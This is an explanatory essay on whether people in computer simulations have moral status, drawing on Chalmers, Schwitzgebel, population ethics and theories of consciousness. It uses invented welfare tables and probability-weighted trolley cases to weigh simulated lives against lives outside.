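# The moral weight of people in simulated worlds, including worlds worse than ours

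## What simulated people are, and what "worse than ours" can mean

A simulated world is a world that runs on a computer. Engineers and scientists already simulate bridges, traffic and galaxies, which raises few moral questions because nobody lives in those simulations. A more detailed simulation could hold people if the computer modelled their brains as well as their surroundings. If such people can be conscious, so that there is something it is like to be them, then whoever runs the computer can benefit or hurt them. Philosophers and forum writers have asked whether anyone may run a simulation that goes badly for its inhabitants when doing so would save lives outside it. For example, a simulated plague might help doctors stop a plague in the outside world.

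### Inhabitants, visitors and the world outside

The moral cases involve simulations in a narrow sense, meaning computer processes that model a world with people or other minds in it. The word is also used more broadly. David Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022) begins its history of simulation with the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek box of bronze gears about two thousand years old that tracked the Sun and Moon. Bradford Saad's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) defines simulations as systems designed and created to model other processes, and includes setups that plug a living person into a virtual environment.

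Chalmers calls a biological being who connects to a simulation from outside a "biosim", and one whose brain is part of the simulation a "pure sim". Neo in *The Matrix* is a biosim, because his body lies in a pod while the machine feeds his senses. In the film *Free Guy*, a woman with an ordinary life outside the game plays the character Molotov Girl, whereas Guy exists only in the game. Here, "simulated person" means someone like Guy. If the computer is switched off, a person using a headset is still in her living room, but a simulated person is gone.

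Chalmers also likens simulated people to the nonplayer characters of video games, such as guards and shopkeepers that no human controls, since both belong wholly to the simulation. But a typical guard follows a few rules (walk this route, shout at intruders) and has no simulated brain, while the simulated people Chalmers imagines have simulated brains and bodies and go through birth, growth, ageing and death. Many kinds of character could fall between these two. Saad mentions a 2023 project that put 25 characters driven by ChatGPT into a small virtual society, and he thought it unclear at the time whether any existing computer technology was the right sort to produce consciousness.

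The outside world is the world that contains the computer running the simulation. It may itself be a simulation, run on a computer further out. A world that nobody simulates is called base reality. Chalmers argues that what happens in a virtual world really happens, so "outside" is a better word than "real" for the world that contains the computer.

### Status, welfare and weight

People who argue about simulated worlds often confuse three questions: whether the inhabitants matter morally at all, how well their lives go, and how much their welfare should count compared with that of others.

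Simulated people count morally if they have moral status, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines as mattering to some degree for one's own sake. A dog whose pain matters for the dog's sake has moral status, unlike a vase that matters only because people want it. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 works on robots, programs and simulations and found wide agreement that some artificial entities could warrant moral consideration, now or later. Some of that agreement rests on concern about what cruelty to machines would do to human society, which is not a reason to consider machines for their own sake. The most common criterion was consciousness or sentience (the capacity for good and bad experiences), though some writers proposed autonomy, rationality or dignity instead. If moral status requires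 consciousness, simulated people can have it only if a computer can be conscious, which philosophers still dispute.

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. Chalmers holds that life in a virtual world can in principle be as good or as bad as a corresponding life outside it. A simulated childhood might be happy or wretched, and the computer it runs on does not determine which.

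The idea of moral weight comes mostly from work on animals. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, describes a moral weight, very roughly, as the adjustment that makes the estimated effects of helping different kinds of animal comparable. One might adjust because a being can hold less welfare, or because each unit of its welfare counts for less. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* rules out the second reason by assuming that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. On this approach, beings differ in their welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst state a being can be in at a given time. If a chicken's range were a tenth of a human's (a figure the group uses only as an illustration), then moving a chicken a quarter of the way along its range would do a tenth as much good as doing the same for a human, though the chicken would not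 matter any less as an individual.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there can be a much stronger reason to save one being than another even when both have the same moral status, because death may harm one of them more. Suppose a simulated woman lives in a program that will end tomorrow whatever anyone does, and a man outside has forty good years ahead. A rescuer who can save only one of them has a strong reason to pick the man. That reason doesn't depend on what the woman runs on. It would be just as strong if she were a hospital patient with a day to live.

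### Three ways of being worse than ours

"Worse than ours" can describe a simulated world's events, its inhabitants' situation, or the lives they end up living.

Most obviously, a simulated world may be worse than ours because it contains a war, plague or conquest that ours escaped, or a longer and bloodier version of one we went through. Researchers would have reasons to build such worlds. Chalmers imagines historians asking how the Second World War would have gone had Hitler not attacked the Soviet Union, and military planners simulating a nuclear war. He also imagines people of the 23rd century, whose recent past differed from ours, changing a few parameters in a simulation and getting our early 21st century, including the pandemic. An ancestor simulation, in which a later civilisation simulates people like its own forebears, would reproduce much of the past's suffering even if nobody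 added to it.

The inhabitants of a simulated world can be in a bad situation even if its events are mild. They may be deceived about where they live, and they depend on an operator they have never met, who can delete them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a simulation that contains a single city. Anyone who travels past the edge vanishes, then reappears on "returning" with false memories of the trip, and all the news from elsewhere is invented. Susan Schneider has raised the possibility that superintelligent AIs might design simulations partly to deceive. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies to both. He argues that in a simulation that models a whole universe faithfully, most of the inhabitants' beliefs are true, so they are not deceived merely by being in it. He also doubts that the one-city world would take as little computation as it appears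 to, because the obvious source of detailed memories of San Francisco is a detailed simulation of San Francisco. He does not claim that deceptive simulations are impossible, and a builder who wanted one could presumably make it.

How much an undetected deception harms the person deceived depends on what welfare is. On hedonism, which Rethink Priorities adopts as a working assumption, only how experiences feel matters, so the contented resident of the one-city world is not harmed by her false memories. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine supports the opposite view. The machine would give its user any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank, and Nozick thought she had a reason to refuse, because she would only seem to be doing things. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers reports, 77 per cent said they would not enter and 13 per cent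 said they would. The result applies only partly to simulated people, because they make choices and have real dealings with one another, unlike the user of Nozick's machine. Nozick's worry does apply to the false memories and the invented news.

The remaining sense concerns the lives themselves, which may be net-negative, meaning worse for the person living them than no life at all. Some common measures exclude such lives. Health economists count benefits in disability-adjusted life years, which combine early death with illness, and Rethink Priorities notes that this framework doesn't allow for states worse than death. Rethink Priorities drops that restriction for animals, and finds it quite plausible that many chickens on intensive farms are in net-negative states. Anyone assessing a simulated catastrophe needs to drop it too, or they will leave out the worst outcomes.

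A world can be worse than ours in one sense but not in another. People can live through a war and still have lives worth living, and a peaceful simulated village can be full of contented people whom an operator plans to delete that night. So knowing that a world is worse than ours in its events or its situation isn't enough to tell whether its inhabitants would have been better off never existing.

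### Worse than ours and still better than nothing

Suppose a neutral life, neither good nor bad for the person living it, scores 0, and a typical life in our world scores 10. Ten such typical lives then total 100. Here are three invented simulated villages, each with ten conscious inhabitants.

| Village | What happens there | Welfare of the ten | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | A long war, with hunger and rationing | Ten at 4 | 40 |
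| Split | A plague that ruins some lives and spares others | Eight at 6, two at −9 | 30 |
| Wretched | A brutal conquest that nobody escapes | Ten at −3 | −30 |

All three worlds are much worse than ours, but only Wretched has a negative sum. Split's sum is positive even though two of its people have lives they would have been better off without. A world can therefore contain net-negative lives without being net-negative itself.

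Whether to create any of these villages, assuming that it affects nobody else, is a question in population ethics, the study of choices that change who exists and how many people exist. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. In *Population Ethics*, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) calculate this total by multiplying the number of people by their average welfare, so 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 are equally good. By that rule, creating Lean is good, creating Split is slightly less good, and creating Wretched is bad. A larger population can also make up for lower average welfare. Twenty-five people at Lean's level equal ten of us, and a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any given flourishing population. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It is a more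 serious problem if a computer could run very many modest lives cheaply.

Some philosophers avoid that conclusion by adopting a critical-level view, on which an extra life improves the world only by the amount its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. With a threshold of 5, Lean scores ten times (4 − 5), or −10, so creating it makes things worse even though everyone in it has a life worth living. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes a problem with this view, which the same figures illustrate. One extra person with a miserable life at −4 scores −9, so the view ranks creating that person above creating the ten in Lean. That is hard to accept, which gives some support to the simpler view that a world like Lean, despite its hardship, is better than nothing.

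Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Jan Narveson's slogan was "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If existing can't be better for you than never existing, then nobody gains when an operator creates Lean. But in its strict form, the same reasoning implies that nobody loses when the operator creates Wretched, which few people can believe. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer gives the example of Miserable Zeke, whom you can create by pushing a button and whose life would hold 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Pummer takes it as clear that creating Zeke is wrong, and holds that a sound person-affecting view can say so because there is a case against it from Zeke's own point of view.

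This leads to the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is wrong to create a miserable life but there is no duty to create a happy one. On this view, creating Lean is permissible, though nobody has a moral reason to do it for its inhabitants' sake, and creating Wretched is wrong. The verdict on Split depends on the version of the asymmetry. The simplest version gives the eight good lives no weight and the two bad ones full weight, so an empty computer is better than Split. Chappell and colleagues think this is perverse when most people in a world have excellent lives and only a few suffer. On a more complicated version, a good life is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as no life, so Split and the empty computer can't be ranked.

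Suppose creating Lean and creating a gentler village with everyone at 10 were each exactly as good as creating nothing. The two villages would then be equally good, which they plainly aren't. Greaves credits this argument to John Broome. The argument matters especially for simulators, who may be choosing how hard to make a world as well as whether to run it.

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Knutsson, who defends one, holds that it would be immoral to raise the welfare of people who are already doing well at the expense of someone else's negative welfare. By similar reasoning, the eight good lives in Split do not make up for the two bad ones, so Split should not be run. Lean is acceptable, at least if the view is applied to whole lives, since no one in it falls below zero. On a stricter view that counts each episode of suffering, Lean would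 be objectionable too, because there is hunger in it.

### Weighing lives inside against lives outside

So far nobody outside has gained anything. In most of the hard cases somebody does, or might, and the usual way to handle the "might" is to multiply by probabilities. *How Important Is Population Ethics* (2014), an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, assumes for simplicity that a 1 per cent chance of saving 100 lives is as good as saving one life for certain. Extending the rule from uncertain rescues to uncertain minds gives a simple comparison:

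- **Inside:** the chance that the inhabitants are conscious × their number × their average welfare.
- **Outside:** the number of lives saved × the welfare each would gain × the chance that the simulation is what saves them.

On the total view, running the simulation is worthwhile if the two add up to more than zero, leaving aside the cost of the computer. The inside figure is negative when the average life is net-negative. (Someone who thinks simulated welfare weighs less, unit for unit, would shrink it further by a discount.)

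The last factor on the outside line is how much the simulation raises the chance that the people get saved, which is easy to overestimate. If a vaccine has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time with the simulation and a 59 per cent chance without it, the factor is one percentage point.

If there is an even chance that Wretched's inhabitants are conscious, the inside figure is 0.5 × 10 × −3, or −15. Suppose the conquest is research that could save 100 people outside, each of whom would gain 10. If the simulation raises their chance of rescue by 1 percentage point, the outside figure is 10 and the total is −5, which counts against running it. If it raises their chance by 2 points, the outside figure is 20 and the total is 5, which counts in favour. The break-even point is 1.5 points, and no one is likely to know the increase that precisely.

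The choice of population ethics changes these sums as much as the probabilities do. On the total view, Split has an inside figure of +15, so it can be justified even if it saves no one. Under the simple asmmetry, only the two bad lives count, so the figure is −9 and Split must save people to be justified. An operator may also be able to reduce the inside harm without losing the benefit. Saad observes that a simulation of nuclear winter could help people recover from a real one whether or not its inhabitants were conscious. If people could learn the same lesson from unconscious characters, the benefit would not justify using conscious ones.

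Rights-based views reject the plain sum. Their defenders hold that beings with full moral status, the kind that adult humans have, are protected against killing, experiments and directly inflicted suffering, even when violating that protection would save several others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the protection may give way when a very large number of lives is at stake, though there would still be reason for regret. If simulated people have full moral status, releasing a plague into a village that is already running looks like an experiment on unconsenting people, however many lives it is expected to save. The case is less clear if the plague is part of the village's design from the start, because its victims would otherwise never have lived. Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory must leave some room for overall good, so a rights theorist who forbids Wretched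 still has to compare outcomes and say whether Lean is better than an empty computer.

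## Whether simulated people count: five of them or one person outside

A simulated plague can wrong the people in it only if they count morally. Chalmers devotes a chapter of *Reality+* to whether they do, building up to a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill either five simulated people or one ordinary human, depending on which track it takes. Suppose the five live on a computer on one of the tracks, with no backup. Chalmers says you may not kill the five to save the one, and he reaches that conclusion through a series of simpler cases.

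### Torture, zombies and Vulcans

In the first case, an intelligence agency wants to know how people react to torture, so it builds simulated humans with fully working simulated brains and tortures them instead of real people. Chalmers thinks it is natural to ask whether the simulated people feel anything. The experiment is horrific if they suffer, but perhaps acceptable if they aren't conscious. The agency's results are useful only if simulated people react as people outside do, but making the simulation more accurate also makes it more likely that they suffer.

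Chalmers tests whether consciousness is what matters by using philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave like people but have no experiences. A trolley is heading for one conscious human, and the driver can switch it to a track where it will kill five zombies. Most people Chalmers has informally polled would switch, though a small minority think zombies count as much as humans do.

The polls suggest that conscious beings matter more than unconscious ones. They leave open whether unconscious beings matter at all, so Chalmers tries a more extreme choice, between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. Some people still save the chicken. Others save the zombies, presumably because they think intelligent behaviour counts for something, and Chalmers admits that his own intuition wavers. In the book he still holds that zombies have no moral status, since nothing can be good or bad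 for a zombie from its own perspective. He was less firm in an interview about the book, the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), where he allowed that planning or reasoning might carry some moral weight without consciousness, though he would still kill an unconscious being before an equivalent conscious one.

The philosopher Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, holds that a being counts morally only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers's counterexample is the Vulcan, a more extreme version of Mr Spock from *Star Trek*. A Vulcan is conscious. It sees, hears and thinks, and may want to advance science or raise a family, but it never has good or bad feelings. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill a planet of Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and that a Vulcan matters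 about as much as a human.

Robert Wiblin, one of Chalmers's two interviewers in 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, distrusted that intuition. He argued that a mind without feelings is hard to imagine, so people may imagine it with some feelings anyway, and that killing creatures that can fight back is a bad habit whatever they feel. Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, replied that these explanations apply to zombies too, yet she was much more hesitant about killing five Vulcans than five zombies. Wiblin then said he had no qualms about turning off a computer with a camera that sees but does not act or feel. Chalmers largely agreed, and suggested that bare sensation brings only a little moral status, while thought and reflection bring much more.

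The dispute between Singer and Chalmers matters in practice to simulators. Someone who wanted to run a simulated war without cruelty could try to build inhabitants who feel neither pain nor pleasure. Singer's view implies that nobody in that war would count, while Chalmers's implies that the war would still kill people who matter. But the choice between the five and the one doesn't depend on this dispute, because simulated humans copied faithfully from ordinary ones would have pleasures and pains if they had any experiences at all.

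### The argument about the five

With those cases in place, Chalmers's argument is short. Written out as premises and conclusions, it runs:

1. A perfect simulation of a human brain has the same sort of consciousness as the original brain.
2. Consciousness is all that matters for moral status.
3. So simulated humans have the same moral status as ordinary humans.
4. It is wrong to kill five beings to save one other being of the same moral status.
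5. So it is wrong to kill five simulated humans to save one ordinary human.

Chalmers doesn't state the fourth step. Few people would dispute it if the lives at stake were otherwise alike, but more would if the five had only an hour left to live.

His answer rules out steering the trolley into the five, but it doesn't settle whether you may steer it away from them and into the one. That is the ordinary trolley problem, and some people who accept everything above would still refuse to kill one person to save five, whether or not any of them are simulated.

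### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives the main argument for that premise. It defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. To specify it, you list the parts, the states each can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs from outside. The two systems must match in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. For brains, Chalmers expects that the level of single neurons will be enough.

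The argument begins by supposing that the principle is false:

1. Suppose that a machine called Robot, made of silicon chips, has exactly the functional organisation of your brain but no experiences.
2. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to the same signals and sends out the same ones. Nothing in your behaviour changes.
3. The surgeon replaces a second neuron, then a third, and carries on until only chips remain. You are now a copy of Robot, so your experiences must have gone somewhere along the way.
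4. Perhaps they vanished all at once. Then replacing a single neuron wiped out a rich field of experience, and the surgeon could turn it on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers argues that no known law of nature has a jump like that, and that any particular cut-off would be arbitrary.
5. Perhaps they faded instead. Then halfway along there is someone, whom Chalmers calls Joe, with faded experiences. At a basketball game Joe exclaims about the bright red uniforms, because he behaves exactly as you would, but he sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache and feels a mild twinge. He is rational and attentive, and he is wrong about everything he is experiencing.
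6. Neither possibility is believable, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers says this is an argument from plausibility, not a proof. An opponent can still accept Joe or the sudden blackout, though Chalmers finds both implausible.

Some critics, including the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, doubt that the surgeon could replace neurons in this way without affecting behaviour. Godfrey-Smith asks how exactly a simulation would have to match the timing of real neurons. Chalmers replies that the match needn't be exact. Brains are noisy, so any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later, and the person would still have behaved reasonably. The chips only need to preserve humanlike behaviour, without patients saying that their experiences are fading.

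Chalmers says that nothing is wrong with the way Joe functions, which makes it hard to believe that he could be so wrong about his own experience. Ned Block answers that something plainly is wrong, because the processes Joe uses to report on his experience are misfiring. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organisation matches yours assumes what the argument was supposed to show. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, finds that complaint understandable but expects that somebody may repair the argument, since something bizarre is clearly happening to Joe.

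Mogensen's own reply is more ambitious. A brain with one chip in it is still a brain and a box of chips is not, but no particular chip makes the difference. Now suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as water is H2O. Swapping neurons for chips preserves the pattern, so Joe's experience never fades from red to pink, and he is not deluded in the way Chalmers describes. The only change is in how clearly the pattern counts as *brain* activity. Midway through the series there is no fact about whether it does, and therefore no fact about whether Joe sees vivid red or nothing at all. This also means that no single chip definitely ends his experience.

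This reply depends on two controversial assumptions: that an experience is a brain-wide pattern, and that it can be indeterminate whether someone is conscious. The second is hard to accept if Joe has a headache, because there would be no fact about whether it hurt. The reply weakens Chalmers's argument by showing how someone who already thinks consciousness is biological can keep that belief without absurdity. But Mogensen doesn't try to show that Robot is unconscious, and the reply is not evidence for the biological view.

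Even if the argument succeeds, it only covers a brain made of billions of separate chips, each doing one neuron's job. A simulated person is a program, and may run on an ordinary computer with a few processors doing all of those jobs in turn. In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers calls the all-silicon brain "akin to a simulation" of the original and extends his conclusion to simulated people. Some of his opponents accept the conclusion for the silicon brain but reject it for simulated people.

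### Why a simulated brain might not be conscious

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument against conscious programs. In the thought experiment, as retold in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025), a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for arranging Chinese characters. People outside read the results as sensible answers, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols by rule, can simulate a mind without having one. People often make the same point by comparing a simulated brain to a simulated storm. The storm gets no one wet, so they see no reason to expect the brain to feel anything.

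The comparison with wetness is weaker than it sounds, because whether a simulation has the property it models depends on the property. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Addition is a matter of how information is processed, and wetness isn't. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like addition or wetness.

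*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives the most careful recent version of this answer. The paper concedes to critics that a computer isn't shown to be conscious just because someone can interpret it as a brain, since with a clever enough code an observer can describe almost any physical system as running almost any computation. It also concedes that matching behaviour isn't enough, because a giant table listing a response to every possible history of inputs would behave exactly like a person while sharing none of the person's inner workings. Kanai and Ma therefore require that the computer's own physical states make the relevant differences, and that disturbing one part changes the others as it would in a brain. If consciousness depends on that kind of organisation, anything that has it is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation,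 and someone who denies that such a simulation is conscious has to say which structure it lacks.

Their conclusion is conditional, and they don't claim that present computers meet the condition. They accept that a digital simulation may lack consciousness if consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields or metabolism. Their argument also makes it harder to judge from behavior whether a simulated person is conscious. An onlooker could not tell from a villager's screams whether the villager had a working simulated brain or was an elaborate table of responses.

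Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how far the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies the theory to computers. A physical computer would probably lack this structure whatever program it ran, because it would break down into many small parts instead of forming one causal whole. A computer that simulated neural activity in extraordinary detail would therefore remain unconscious, but a silicon brain whose physical causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's would be conscious as we are. Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 result by Findlay and colleagues showing that a computer with its program stored in memory can match another system's functions perfectly without matching its consciousness, as IIT measures it.

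People who think the mind is physical can be found on both sides of this dispute, and so can people who don't. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) notes that integrated information theory (IIT) is physicalist, and that the biologist Michael Levin's non-physicalist picture supports the idea that minds don't depend on what they're made of.

A defender of Chalmers could answer IIT by extending the surgeon's work, so that one processor takes over the jobs of two neighbouring chips, then four, until a single processor does everything. The patient reports at every stage that she feels fine, and the old dilemma returns. Defenders of IIT have to say that at some stage she stops feeling anything, although her reports never change. This is consistent with their view that what a system does doesn't determine what it experiences, but Joe was so hard to believe in because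 his behaviour and experience were separated in the same kind of way.

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Chalmers replies that a shared processor is only a detail of how the computer carries out the interactions among 84 billion simulated neurons. He adds that if Tononi is right anyway, people can upload themselves to parallel hardware instead. That is a good answer for people who can choose their own hardware, but it is less help to anyone deciding how to treat a simulated village that already runs on ordinary machines.

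Biological naturalism makes the more demanding claim that consciousness depends on being a living organism. Its leading defender is the neuroscientist Anil Seth, and *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical reading, grants that his case for the view is probably the most developed. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. Simulated people are an odd case for him because their brains compute much the same things as ours, but eating simulated bread doesn't keep any physical body alive.

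In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a reply to Seth, Johannes Kleiner agrees that science needs biological naturalism but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, someone could in principle build them into a machine. Godfrey-Smith proposes more specifically that consciousness depends centrally on electrical oscillations in neurons as ions cross their membranes. Chalmers accepts that consciousness may arise this way in humans, but not that it must do so everywhere. He says a computer running a simulation also contains real oscillations, since its parts really affect one another. He and Godfrey-Smith disagree about how much of the brain's physical detail those oscillations must share.

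*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts most theories of consciousness using five levels at which one might describe a conscious being: its behaviour, its computations, its intrinsic causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its interaction with an environment. A faithfully simulated person matches an ordinary one in behaviour and computation. Integrated information theory implies that she does not match in causal structure if the simulation runs on ordinary hardware. Whether she is an organism depends on whether a simulated metabolism counts as a real one. The environment is less of a problem, because simulated people have a world to live in. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes one view on which an emulated brain needs only a simulated body good enough to let it interact with its surroundings.

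So the first premise can be disputed, but a person could accept some of the objections without accepting the others. The premise is most secure for a detailed simulation on brain-like hardware, and less secure for the same simulation on an ordinary computer. The storm comparison alone gives little reason to reject the premise in either case.

### What philosophers and other experts believe

No large survey of philosophers has established how many accept Chalmers's first premise, but the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Chalmers runs with David Bourget, comes close. About 39 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and about 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it. On mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain, about 27 per cent thought the person would survive and about 54 per cent thought she would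 die. The uploading result doesn't necessarily count against consciousness in simulated people, because the question was about identity. Someone can believe that the emulation would be fully conscious but a different person.

People who work on the subject are much more confident. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median participant gave a 90 per cent chance that a computer system with subjective experience is possible in principle, and participants judged brain simulations the kind most likely to have it. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. This is a serious concern, since people who think the idea is confused are unlikely to complete a long questionnaire about the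 welfare of digital minds. Chalmers told the Future of Life Institute only that he was more than 50 per cent confident that conscious humanlike simulations are possible.

### Does the same consciousness bring the same status?

Even if the five simulated people are as conscious as anyone, Chalmers considers two reasons someone might think they count for less. Ordinary humans might have a higher status because they live in base reality, or brief simulations might count for less because they don't last as long.

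He replies by reversing the roles. Suppose we find out we are the simulated ones, and our simulators propose to kill five of us to save one of their own people in the next universe up. Most of us would say their power to do it doesn't make it right. If so, we can't claim a better right over conscious people in the simulations we make.

The possibility that we are simulated ourselves is a good argument against the idea that being simulated lowers a person's moral status. Anyone who holds that idea must accept that her own children may count for less than a stranger in another universe, depending on whether our world is a simulation, which she may never be able to check. Few people would regard their children differently if they learned that our world was simulated.

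But the reversal can't support the claim that simulated people are conscious, because we already assume this when we imagine ourselves inside the simulation with our experiences intact. A biological naturalist, who thinks simulated brains aren't conscious, can reply that she is conscious and therefore isn't simulated, so the question of what simulators may do to her doesn't arise. Chalmers accepts that if simulated brains were unconscious, this reasoning would be sound and we could easily rule out that we are simulated.

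The reversal is also compatible with partiality. A father who pulls his daughter from a river before he helps two strangers doesn't think the strangers have a lower moral status. Simulators might similarly say that they owe more to their own people. That could justify rescuing the one person outside before the five simulated people. It is much harder to see how it could justify killing the five, since few people think the father may drown the strangers to save his daughter.

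Chalmers does not consider short lives carefully enough. If our world had begun ten minutes ago, complete with false memories, and would run for another fifty years, our short past would seem irrelevant to whether anyone may hurt or kill us. A short future reduces what a person loses by dying, as with the woman whose program was to end tomorrow, but an hour of torture would be just as bad for her as for anyone else.

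Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), state the general idea as a principle of substrate non-discrimination. Two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in the material that implements them. They compare rejecting the principle to racism, since the material matters no more than skin colour does. A companion principle applies to beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so simulated people don't have a lower moral status because someone built them on purpose.

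Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle is easier to accept than Chalmers's second premise, that consciousness is all that matters, because it also mentions functionality. Someone who thinks intelligence matters too will reject Chalmers's premise but can still accept the principle, because a faithfully simulated human matches an ordinary one in both intelligence and consciousness. Equal status for the five simulated people therefore follows from the principle even if Chalmers is wrong about zombies.

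In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza put the burden of proof on those who would give artificial beings less moral consideration than humans. They argue that if one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, there must be some relevant difference between them. There could be artificial beings that don't differ from humans in any relevant way, and these would deserve the same consideration as humans. The argument doesn't specify which differences are relevant, so its strength depends on whether the differences people propose are relevant.

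One possible reason to count simulated people for less is that created beings owe their makers a debt for their existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza respond with the example of a couple who have a son only on the understanding that they may end his life whenever they like, and who painlessly kill him after some happy years. The killing is monstrous even though he owes them his existence. If anything, Schwitzgebel and Garza think, makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers, because they are responsible for what their creations are like and the situation they are in.

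Another candidate is membership of the human species, which many people use to explain why a newborn baby counts for more than an adult pig. Simulated people have no cells, so they are not human in the biological sense. But the role reversal also makes this distinction hard to maintain. If we turned out to be simulated, we would either go on calling ourselves human, in which case simulated people can be human, or decide that being human had never been what mattered.

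### Deciding with a 10 per cent or a 50 per cent chance

The driver can decide without settling the theory of consciousness, by multiplying the five lives by the chance that the simulated people are conscious, as in the sums for Wretched. The next table shows what the five count for on this method, and how many simulated people it would take to match one person outside. It is based on the assumptions that simulated people would count fully if they were conscious, and that everyone involved has an equally long and good life ahead.

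| Chance that the simulated people are conscious | Expected loss if the five die, in lives | Simulated people who together match one person outside |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 100 |
| One in a million | 0.000005 | 1,000,000 |

By this reckoning, killing the five simulated people to save the one human is wrong if the probability that simulated people count is above 20 per cent, and right if it is below. Informed people's estimates fall well to either side of that threshold. The number of simulated people matters too. At 10 per cent, killing five to save the human would be right, but killing eleven would be wrong. A philosopher as sceptical as Godfrey-Smith could therefore save the human while Chalmers spared the simulated people, without either of them being careless or cruel.

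Doubt about status lowers the figures further. Suppose someone thinks the five have a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and, if they are, an 80 per cent chance of having equal status. If she counts them for nothing otherwise, she should multiply their weight by 40 per cent. The chance that they are conscious may also depend on the hardware. Suppose she gives functionalism a 50 per cent chance of being true, IIT 20 per cent and biological naturalism 30 per cent. If the five run on chips arranged like a brain, their chance of being conscious is 70 per cent, because functionalism and IIT would both allow it. On an ordinary computer it is 50 per cent, because only functionalism would.

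The expected figures also don't show how the risk is spread. If the five run on the same kind of program and the same kind of machine, they are probably all conscious or all unconscious. An expected loss of 2.5 lives then means an even chance of losing five people or nobody. A driver who spares the five therefore faces an even chance of having let a man die to save software that feels nothing. People who care about avoiding the worst outcome will be more protective of the simulated people than the table's expected figures alone would justify, while people who think it especially bad to sacrifice someone who is certainly conscious for someone who may not be will be less protective.

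Chandaria and colleagues write that treating unconscious machines as conscious could divert resources from people and animals who can suffer, while the opposite mistake could permit suffering on an enormous scale. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. At the switch, a mistake in either direction results in somebody's death. In the torture case, the agency loses only some information if it cancels an experiment on unconscious programs. If it runs the experiment on a thousand simulated prisoners with a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, the expected harm equals the torture of a hundred people. A chance of consciousness too low to justify sacrificing a man for five simulated people can easily be high enough to forbid the experiment.

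Multiplying in this way has a well-known drawback. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. However unlikely the promise, a big enough reward makes paying up look like a good bet. A mugger could do the same with simulated people by claiming that his phone holds a trillion of them and that he will delete them all unless you push a bystander onto the track. If you give his story even one chance in a billion, the expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, so by this reasoning you should push, though almost nobody thinks you should.

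One reply to Pascal's mugging is that the mugger offers no evidence for his number, and that the bigger the number he claims, the less you should believe him. This works well against a stranger on the street. It works less well for an operator who knows exactly how many people her computer is simulating and is unsure only whether they are conscious, because her doubt doesn't grow as she adds more of them.

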